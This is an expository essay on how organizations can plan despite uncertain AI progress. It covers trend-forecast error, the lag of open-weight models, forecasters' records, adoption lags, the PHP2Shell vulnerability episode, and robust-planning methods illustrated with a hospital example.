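Even with a perfect measure, a forecast from a trend gets less accurate the further ahead it extends. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how much less accurate in their 2016 paper *How predictable is technological progress?*, using cost data for 53 technologies, including solar panels. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each period it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last *m* changes, then projects the cost τ periods ahead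 from today's value at that rate.

Such a forecast goes wrong in two ways. The shocks between now and then accumulate, which contributes τσ² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly off, with variance σ²/*m*, and the forecast repeats that mistake in each of the τ periods, which contributes τ²σ²/*m*. The typical error is therefore

σ√(τ + τ²/*m*).

With eight past changes, the forecast error is 1.06σ one period ahead and 2.45σ four periods ahead. At long range the second term dominates, so the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of periods ahead.

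Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting. For each past date, they made a forecast using only the few years of data before it, then compared the forecast with what happened. After they scaled the errors by each technology's volatility, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. The fit was better when they allowed shocks in neighboring years to be correlated, which makes the expected errors somewhat larger than the simple formula gives. The likely size of a forecast's error could be estimated for slow and fast technologies alike, which is strong support for planning on trends.

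Suppose that AI capability changes in half-year steps with a standard deviation, σ, of half a doubling, a figure chosen only for illustration. A forecast based on eight past steps would typically be off by 0.53 doublings (a factor of 1.4) after six months and 1.2 doublings (a factor of 2.3) after two years, errors small enough for a hospital to plan with.

But the formula assumes that the drift is constant, so it accounts for error in estimating the drift but not for a change in it. Suppose a planner expects a doubling every seven months and the doubling time drops to 3.6 months. The forecast falls behind by about 0.8 doublings every six months. After two years it is too low by 3.2 doublings, or a factor of nine, which is more than two and a half times the error the formula predicts.

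Averaging over more history slows the response to a change of pace. One year after a change, a planner who averages the last eight half-years has moved the estimate only a quarter of the way to the new pace, while one who averages the last two has moved it all the way. But when the pace has not changed, the ordinary error four steps ahead is larger with the shorter average, at 3.46σ for *m* = 2 compared with 2.45σ for *m* = 8. No averaging period is best in both situations, and the short public record makes it harder to choose one. *Time Horizon 1.1* includes only 11 models that set a new record.

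The hospital's contract shows that a rough forecast may still be enough. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the cheaper rival tool was about 22 months away, with a typical error of about four months under the illustrative σ. The five-year contract pays only if the tool takes longer than 40 months. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the tool would take about 43 months, and the hospital would lose about $25,000 by choosing monthly terms. If the tool arrived as forecast, the hospital would lose about $162,000 by signing for five years. It should therefore take the monthly contract without settling which trend is right.

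### What will be free to download, and when

Some planners can rely on the lag between open-weight and closed models instead of extrapolating a curve. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come mostly from Chinese developers and have trailed the best closed models by months. A planner can therefore assume that a model about as good as today's best public one will be downloadable within a year, and treat that as a minimum. Once an organization has a model on its own computers, no vendor can withdraw it or raise its price. Adding the delay between a model's internal use and its public release gives a rough date for when downloadable models will match today's internal ones.

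Since January 2026, Epoch AI has put the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months on the ECI. One model shows how imprecise that figure is. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored slightly less in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro slightly more that November. That puts Kimi K2.6 five to about eight months behind the closed models, but the margin of error on its score, from 148 to 159, is wide enough to include the scores of many competing models.

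The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the type of test. In 2026 it was about four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and about eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers train on public questions or similar material, so their models do better on them than on unfamiliar work. Estimates also differ because some researchers measure back from an open model's release to the date when a closed model first reached the same score, while others estimate how long the current gap will take to close, which nobody can know until an open model has caught up.

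A hospital's notes appear on no public benchmark, so ten months is a safer assumption for it than four. The hospital also needs to budget for computers that can run a very large model. The rule holds only as long as companies keep releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba has released the weights of many models, but it offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service.

### How the forecasts have done

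A planner who had followed METR's original trend would have greatly underestimated current models. In early 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour and METR's doubling time was about seven months, which implies a horizon of roughly seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found 27 hours, which the old trend would not have reached until around December 2027, about 13 months later. The true error could be larger, since METR measured the 27 hours on tasks it had made harder.

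Professional and amateur AI forecasters did little better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced fairly accurate forecasts.

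Many of these predictions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
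| 80 percent task time horizon by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters missed by far more on mathematics and programming than on AI use and revenue. Most also expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. These panels may therefore have been more useful to planners who care about hiring or sales than to those who care about what models can do.

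The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The researchers evidently made a large error despite knowing the field. Todd, who had been more bullish than most on other questions, had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

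Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too low elsewhere. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate between the fast trend and the slow one. That was a reasonable choice about how much history to average, but the fast trend continued. Todd had also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise once they are above near-zero levels, since going from 2 percent to 4 is as large a step as going from 10 to 20. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since.

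Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had a similar experience in much less time. On January 14, 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of around 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra had added a little in case the recent pace held. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

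METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast that Cotra abandoned. The two are hard to compare because METR changed its tasks in between, and Cotra was forecasting for tasks like the old ones. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours would have given about 75 hours by late November, so either the February estimate was too high or the new tasks are harder for their length. Either way, Cotra, a careful forecaster, changed an estimate by a factor of four because of a single noisy measurement near the top of the scale.

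A few outsiders instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they revised in July to about 75 percent. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Even so, it underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

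### Whether insiders knew more or hoped more

Company leaders came closest, perhaps because they had seen models that the public had not. But progress beat expectations throughout the period that Todd scored, so anyone inclined to optimism would have looked well informed. *AI 2027* also came close by predicting rapid progress, and its writers worked outside the companies (though Kokotajlo had earlier been at OpenAI). This suggests that an outsider could do about as well as company leaders by taking fast trends seriously.

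Seeing models one release lag before the public does should also help little with predictions for 18 months ahead. To tell whether insiders' forecasts reflect knowledge or optimism, someone would have to ask insiders and outsiders the same short-range questions and score their answers through a period when progress disappointed, and Todd's record includes no such period.

When insiders' forecasts were wrong, they tended to be too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026 and marked four as wrong. Three of the four came from heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent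 predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about insiders in general. But Amodei's prediction depended on how much millions of programmers outside Anthropic would use AI, and seeing the next model early gives a company no special knowledge of that.

The best evidence that private information matters comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. Its central estimate, as summarized by Mowshowitz, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Forecasters who follow AI full time changed their minds after reading METR's report. Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Davidson wrote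 that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realized.

However, an outsider drew a stronger conclusion from Anthropic's evidence than the company did. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the redacted report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Companies have legal reasons to be careful when addressing investors, so Anthropic's wording may understate what its staff believe.

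These forecasters changed their forecasts in response to news about the speed of research. That speed corresponds to the drift in Farmer and Lafond's model, so revising it changes the forecast for every later date. METR could publish that conclusion despite Anthropic's redactions.

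## The case that adoption, not capability, sets the horizon

Many organizations take years to put a new AI capability to productive use after it becomes available. Some writers argue that this delay, called the adoption lag, determines how far ahead most organizations can plan more than progress in the laboratories does. A better forecast of AI capability helps an organization only if the organization uses new capabilities soon after they go on sale.

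The adoption lag can reverse the hospital's choice of contract. Monthly terms were the better choice because the cheap rival tool was about 22 months from the market, but that calculation assumed the hospital would switch on the day the tool went on sale. If testing the tool, reviewing its privacy terms and retraining staff took 24 months, the hospital would pay the old price for 46 months. Monthly terms would then cost $654,000 over five years, $54,000 more than the five-year contract. The two options cost the same at a lag of 18 months, and the five-year contract is cheaper if the lag is longer. A six-month error in the hospital's estimate of its own lag matters as much as a six-month error in its AI forecast, but the hospital can reduce the first error by looking up how long its last software change took.

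### Invention, products and use

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, not that it is unimportant. They expect AI to transform economies too, but over decades.

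They divide the process into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion comes last. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide it into early adoption, when individuals try the products, and adaptation, when people and institutions change what they do because of them. A laboratory can improve a method in weeks, but an organization takes longer because it has to change jobs, rules and habits, and it moves more slowly still where mistakes can injure people.

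Benchmarks measure the first stage, and good scores do not guarantee a useful product. The essay's example is a tool that Epic, a medical records software company, sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A hospital that planned around the test results would have planned badly, even though nobody had withheld a better model from it.

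If the adoption lag is long and steady, planners get something close to advance notice. A hospital that takes two years to adopt software can already buy most of what it will be using two years from now. When the pace of progress could change without warning, an outsider's forecast of public models stayed useful for about seven months. With a 24-month lag added, the hospital can forecast the tools it will be using about 31 months ahead. That is long enough to plan many purchases, but not a ten-year budget. The forecasting record is consistent with this, since panels missed badly on mathematics but came much closer on how much people would use AI at work.

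Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), where they argued that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, a planner would learn little about the following year from an announcement that a company had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In July they asked whether AI could slow science, given that scientists already publish far more papers than they once did without a matching rise in progress. In September they published a guide to the original essay.

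### Electric motors in factories

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical model from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economist Paul David studied the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened central generating stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still made up less than 5 percent of the capacity that drove factory machinery. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity began to grow quickly only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first stations opened.

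Early adopters of electric motors gained little because they left most of the factory unchanged. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from them to every machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let owners build on a single floor, place machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. These changes called for new buildings, and an owner whose old building still worked had good reason to wait. David found that the growth of motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

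A factory owner in 1900 would have gained little from knowing what Edison's engineers were working on. Electric motors were already on sale, and the owner had more to learn from other factories that were trying new layouts.

The case explains why a lag can occur, but it is a weaker guide to how long the lag will be for AI. Factories had to wait for power stations, wiring and new buildings, whereas AI reaches offices through computers they already own. Vendors can also change the model inside a product that customers already use. Sam Altman of OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the share of ChatGPT's free users using reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent within days of the launch of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically. A hospital might spend two years introducing its first note-drafting tool and then receive a better model overnight.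 David's history suggests that the new model would help only modestly, like a new motor on old shafts, until the hospital reorganized the work around it.

### What studies of AI at work have measured

The best evidence comes from programmers, who took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, linking their activity to data on their AI use. They compared changes in output between developers who took up AI tools and matched developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40 percent. The cumulative gain reached 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But developers using AI started only 50 percent more projects and published only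 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard economic formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen for illustration, output is

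*Y* = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3),

where *A* is the work done with AI, *H* is the human work, and both start at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 (a gain of 180 percent) and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited *A* would raise it by only 26 percent. If *H* doubles as well, output more than doubles. An organization in this position would gain almost nothing from the next model until it found a way to do more reviewing, testing and deciding.

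The study shows that faster coding had not yet produced a matching rise in finished software. It cannot show how long this gap will last, because a lag and a permanent limit look the same until the lag ends. Matching also cannot rule out that developers took up AI just as they were about to get busier. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use. The lack of growth in use is weaker evidence than it may seem, since people have limited time for apps and might be using better ones.

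Management can apparently shorten the adoption lag by spending money on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted. Output per engineer rose by a factor of 2.31, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Individual developers produced more after adopting AI (about 27 percent more in one of the paper's models), and their output rose further as they used it more.

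Spending on AI tools rose much faster than output. While pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, so spending per developer rose at least 17-fold. These figures exclude Cursor, a popular tool, and the time engineers spent writing and reviewing code.

The study covered a single company, and engineers told to double a count can split their work into smaller pieces. A pull request also comes well before the stage where Demirer and colleagues found that most of the gain disappears. New models reached every developer at the same time, so He and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of better models from other changes over the same months. This matters for the adoption argument because output climbed steeply in early 2026, and it is unclear how much of that came from developers learning to use AI and how much from AI improving.

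Company earnings depend even less directly on what the model can do. For *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed organizations online from May 4 to June 8 and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI* reports that 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent said it had contributed to their organization's earnings. The earnings figure had hardly changed in a year. Meanwhile, the share of organizations using AI that were extending it across the whole enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*.

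Rising use with flat returns fits David's history, but it could also occur if AI made people feel productive without helping much, or if competition forced companies to pass their savings on to customers. Respondents reported only whether AI had contributed to earnings, so the 37 percent could have gained far more than a year earlier without changing the figure. They also judged their own organizations, and few companies can trace a change in profit to one cause. The survey does suggest that planners should estimate a separate lag for each kind of work, since 12 percent of respondents said their organizations were using AI agents at scale in IT, compared with 3 percent in manufacturing.

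### Effects that arrive without adoption

AI can still affect an organization quickly if the organization is slow to adopt it but other people are not. A rival clinic might cut its prices after automating its paperwork. Patients might arrive with a model's diagnosis and expect the doctor to discuss it, and students might hand in essays that a model wrote. Attackers might find weaknesses in a hospital's computers with a model the hospital has never tried. In each case, how soon the organization is affected depends on someone else's adoption lag, which may be a few days.

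*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first but denies that AI must therefore resemble earlier technologies. It warns against slowing work on defense while adversaries improve their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that automated searches for software flaws tend to favor defenders, who can search their own code first. In October 2026, flaws in the programming language PHP tested both views.

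Around 70 percent of websites use PHP, by some estimates. Two flaws in how it managed memory and errors, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without a password run commands on a server. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from the nonprofit that supports the language, covers most of the history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer finds the first signs of one flaw while fixing a different problem |
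| July 30, 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP under an OpenAI program |
| August 11 | A Calif researcher and OpenAI separately report that attackers could use the flaw to run code |
| October 17 | First attempted attacks, which Amazon identifies later |
| October 20 | Identification numbers for both flaws circulate online |
| October 21 | PHP releases fixes a day earlier than planned |
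| October 26 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirms that attackers are exploiting the flaws |
| By November 19 | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from the October repair |

In 2024 PHP's security team knew of no practical way to attack the first flaw and disliked every available repair, so work on it repeatedly stalled. The AI-assisted audits of August 2026 demonstrated an attack on it. For the next 71 days, the PHP Foundation, OpenAI, several security firms and some software distributors knew about the danger, but the hospital did not. Those who knew had good reason to keep quiet, since announcing the flaws before the repair was ready would have helped attackers.

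When the news came out, everyone else had only hours to respond. A sensor run by the security company CrowdSec blocked an attack at 10:37 UTC on October 21, almost three and a half hours before PHP released its fix, according to the company's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). A hospital with a PHP website had to decide that afternoon whether to patch it or shut it down, even if nobody on its staff had ever used AI.

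The attacks that followed did much less damage than many had feared. By October 26 a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher's decoy servers recorded 35 successful break-ins, but he had set them up to be easy to attack. By October 29 the security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks, and another firm had described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government, according to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). Attackers had also taken full control of some Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not compromised any site running WordPress, the widely used publishing software, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*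 (2026).

Attackers evidently have adoption lags too. Experts told Greig for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (2026) that most of the attack code in circulation worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. Making it work on many different servers was a separate job, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a capability and its use. Their claim about defenders also held up fairly well, because defenders found the practical attack first and had a fix nearly ready when the news leaked.

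The low number of known victims is a poor measure of the danger. Some victims may not know that attackers got in, and the emergency response probably prevented some break-ins. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted, which cannot be judged from the victim count. The security firm Trail of Bits had built an attack that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers, but did not release it. If someone less careful had built it first, there might have been many more break-ins in October.

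Slow adoption also made the exposure worse. A patch protects only the servers whose owners install it, and Cisco researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get one. At least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions of PHP too old to receive updates. Their owners were as slow to replace old software as other organizations are to adopt AI.

The PHP security team also had to handle far more reports as more researchers used AI to search for flaws. Between July and mid-October it published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation could choose how quickly to use AI in its own work, but it could not control how many reports it received.

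### Own-paced and other-paced decisions

The adoption argument therefore holds for own-paced decisions, where the best choice depends on what the organization itself will have in productive use, but fails for other-paced decisions, where it depends on what attackers, rivals, customers or students do with AI. An organization will usually face both kinds, and a hospital that is slow to adopt AI gains time only on its own-paced decisions.

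The hospital can set its own schedule for training clerks to check notes drafted by software, because they need the training only when the hospital introduces that software. A manufacturer can likewise choose when to reorganize its purchasing office around AI agents. Both can plan using products already on sale and their own records of earlier changes, and an unreleased model would rarely alter what they should do this year.

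The hospital's decision about how quickly it must be able to install an emergency repair is other-paced. Its own adoption lag doesn't protect it, and the people who find the next flaw may be using models it cannot buy. A university that sets take-home essays also faces an other-paced decision, since its students can use a new model on the day of release, however long the university takes to approve it for staff. For decisions like these, the planner again has about seven months of useful foresight, or less if the other party has early access to better models.

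## Plans built to hold up across many futures

Even with a better trend line or a known adoption lag, the hospital would not know what AI will be doing with medical records in ten years, so it could not work out how large a records department to build. A planner in this position can look for a robust plan, one with acceptable results in many different futures, instead of the right forecast. Planners in the oil industry, the US Army and Dutch water management developed most of the methods for this, for reasons unrelated to AI.

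Writing in One Useful Thing in 2024, Mollick urged organizations to plan for four possible futures, in which AI capabilities level off, grow linearly, grow exponentially or reach artificial general intelligence.

### Scenario planning at Shell

In 1965 the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell adopted a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that the future would bring more of the same. Longer-range studies then suggested that oil would soon become scarce and its price unstable, so the company began to experiment with scenarios, which are detailed and consistent accounts of several possible futures. Pierre Wack, who led the work in the 1970s and described how the method developed in *Scenarios* (1985), thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right. Forecasters tend to assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they do well until a major shift, when managers need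 them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. Forecasts that extend a trend in AI capabilities have the same weakness, since they are accurate only until the pace changes.

Shell's early scenarios were not much help either. Planners in France combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's control of the oil market, into four scenarios. A later set for the whole company included one future without surprises, one with much higher taxes in the oil-producing countries, one with weak economic growth and one with more coal and nuclear power. Shell's managers were used to risky decisions, but they could not act on these scenarios. A hospital that wrote one scenario for slow AI progress and another for fast progress would probably have the same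 trouble, because its managers already know that either is possible.

Wack's team made progress by separating what was uncertain from what was predetermined, meaning events that had already happened but whose consequences had not yet appeared. For example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict floods downstream several days later. The team also studied what each oil-producing country would want. It expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years before shrinking, and concluded that Iran would then try to raise prices instead of production. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell's management was ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. According to a later article in Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenarios had never really been about prediction.

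Some of the hospital's future may be predetermined too, since laboratories may already be using some of the AI models it will buy next year. But the hospital has no way to observe those models yet.

### Looking for the assumption that would sink a plan

Scenario planners begin with the outside world and work toward a decision, whereas Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, begin with an organization's existing plan and look for ways it could fail. They developed the method at RAND, a research institute, for the US Army after the end of the Cold War removed the main premise of its plans. The method has five steps, shown here for a hospital that plans to build a full-size records department.

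1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan. The hospital assumes that in ten years a person will still have to check every record.
2. Find the vulnerable ones by asking what could plausibly happen within the planning horizon, not what will happen. Software might become accurate enough that staff check only a sample.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is becoming more or less secure. One might be a large hospital elsewhere that stops checking every record.
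4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption more or less likely to hold. The hospital has little control over AI progress, but it could take part in writing the rules on who must check records.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case an assumption fails anyway. The hospital could design the building so that it can later turn the offices into clinics.

In the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing". The dangerous ones are often so familiar that nobody writes them down. In late 2000, a review of one manufacturer's plans found that they assumed the economic boom would continue, which surprised the head of planning. The market turned down soon afterwards.

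To uncover such assumptions for the Army, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the experts thought could matter, without anyone having to predict them. A hospital could ask its records manager to do the same.

In a business example from the 1980s, Shell was considering a platform costing billions of dollars to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on high gas prices, which depended on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 percent of the market's gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union reformed and the limit no longer held, and they identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one of the politicians whose rise would be a sign of this. Shell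 worked to make the platform cheaper and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices later collapsed, it could buy reserves at half their price of six months earlier. Dewar and colleagues took this account from Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios and had an interest in their reputation.

An organization cannot take every precaution at once, so Dewar and colleagues give a rule for deciding which can wait. If planners expect a warning before an assumption fails, they can postpone an action as long as the warning would leave enough time to complete it. If they expect no warning, they can postpone it only if it would still help after the failure. Otherwise they should consider acting now. Planners can apply the rule without knowing when the assumption will fail, but they must estimate how much warning they will get, and outsiders can easily overestimate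 that for AI.

### Running a plan through thousands of futures

Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations (2^10 − 1). Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider each failure separately, because working through all the combinations would paralyze them. Computers make it possible to work through them all. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a RAND method that uses computer models without treating any single result as the forecast.

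The people affected by a decision first set out their goals, options and uncertainties, and how these are connected. Analysts then run each candidate plan through a model hundreds or thousands of times, varying the uncertain quantities. They search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes. For the hospital, they might find that the full-size department fails whenever software halves the work per record before year six. The group uses these findings to improve the plans, then tests them again. The scenarios are thus results of the test, whereas Shell's planners had to think of theirs in advance.

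An early application compared carbon taxes, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together and neither. The model had 30 uncertain quantities, and RAND's researchers assembled 1,611 sets of values for them. All the sets reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but the emissions they gave for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes and subsidies together held up best. Outsiders face a similar problem with AI models, because the public record is also consistent with very different futures.

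Analysts often compare plans by their regret. A plan's regret in a given future is how far its payoff falls short of the best available plan's payoff in that future. Suppose the hospital can build the full department now, wait, or build half now and leave room for an extension. The table gives invented payoffs in millions of dollars, with regrets in parentheses.

| Plan | Slow AI progress | Progress on trend | Fast AI progress | Worst regret |
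|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in full now | 10 (0) | 4 (1) | −6 (10) | 10 |
| Wait | 2 (8) | 3 (2) | 4 (0) | 8 |
| Build in stages | 7 (3) | 5 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 |

If progress is slow, building in full is best, with a payoff of 10. Waiting has a regret of 10 − 2 = 8, and building in stages has a regret of 10 − 7 = 3. If progress follows the trend, building in stages is best at 5, and the other two regrets are 5 − 4 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2. If progress is fast, waiting is best at 4, and building in full has a regret of 4 − (−6) = 10. Building in stages is best in only one of the three futures, but it has the smallest worst regret because it is never more than $3 million short of the best choice.

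This comparison uses no probabilities, but adding them can change which plan is best. If the hospital puts the chances of slow, trend and fast progress at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected payoff of building in full is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 6.6, compared with 5.9 for building in stages and 2.5 for waiting. If it moves ten percentage points from slow progress to fast, making the chances 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, building in full falls to 5.0 and building in stages becomes the best plan at 5.4.

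But the hospital doesn't need exact probabilities. If the chance of trend progress stays at 30 percent, building in full is best when the chance of fast progress is below about 16 percent, waiting is best when it is above about 59 percent, and building in stages is best in between. Two administrators who put the chance of fast progress at 20 and 50 percent can therefore approve the same plan. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even a perfect forecast would raise the expected payoff only from $5.4 million to $7.3 million, so the hospital should pay no more than $1.9 million for information about AI progress, even if it came from inside an AI laboratory.

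### Pathways and sell-by dates

A robust plan may still fail if nobody changes it. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, point out that a fixed plan is likely to fail if the future differs from every one its planners considered. They suggest planning a sequence of actions and estimating a sell-by date for each, when it will no longer meet the plan's goals. The date depends on the scenario and only needs to be roughly right.

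The planners first define success in measurable terms and compare the present situation with several possible futures to see where it falls short. They list the available actions and estimate when each would stop being enough. They then link the actions into pathways, drawn like a metro map, with a transfer station wherever one action runs out and another can take over. After choosing a few preferred pathways, they add signposts and fallback actions. They carry out only the actions they need now or must take now to keep later choices open, and then monitor the signposts.

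Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water during droughts. They defined success as no floods for a century and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years. They estimated that current policy would be enough for about 30 years and that better management would add another ten. Raising the lake by 1.1 meters each spring would work until after 2100, but it would be expensive and unnecessary before about 2080. Their plan therefore began with using water more efficiently and restricting building so that the lake could still be raised later. People with different political views could agree on these first steps, even though they would prefer different later ones.

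The case was a simplified illustration, and Haasnoot and colleagues relied partly on expert judgment because they lacked a suitable model. In newer modeling, the sell-by date of current policy was about 50 years away instead of 30. That error is large, but it does little harm because the plan had committed to so few actions.

A half-size department at the hospital might be full by year five if AI progress is slow and never fill if progress is fast. If the extension takes two years to build, the hospital must decide by year three whether to build it. It also has to pay at the outset for foundations strong enough to carry the extension, because it could not add them later.

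### Triggers when the best models are hidden

A signpost is an observable quantity that planners watch, and a trigger is the value at which they start a prepared action. The hospital could track how many minutes its staff spend on each record and start the extension if the figure is still above ten at the end of year three. The hospital can measure this itself, so hidden models do not delay the trigger.

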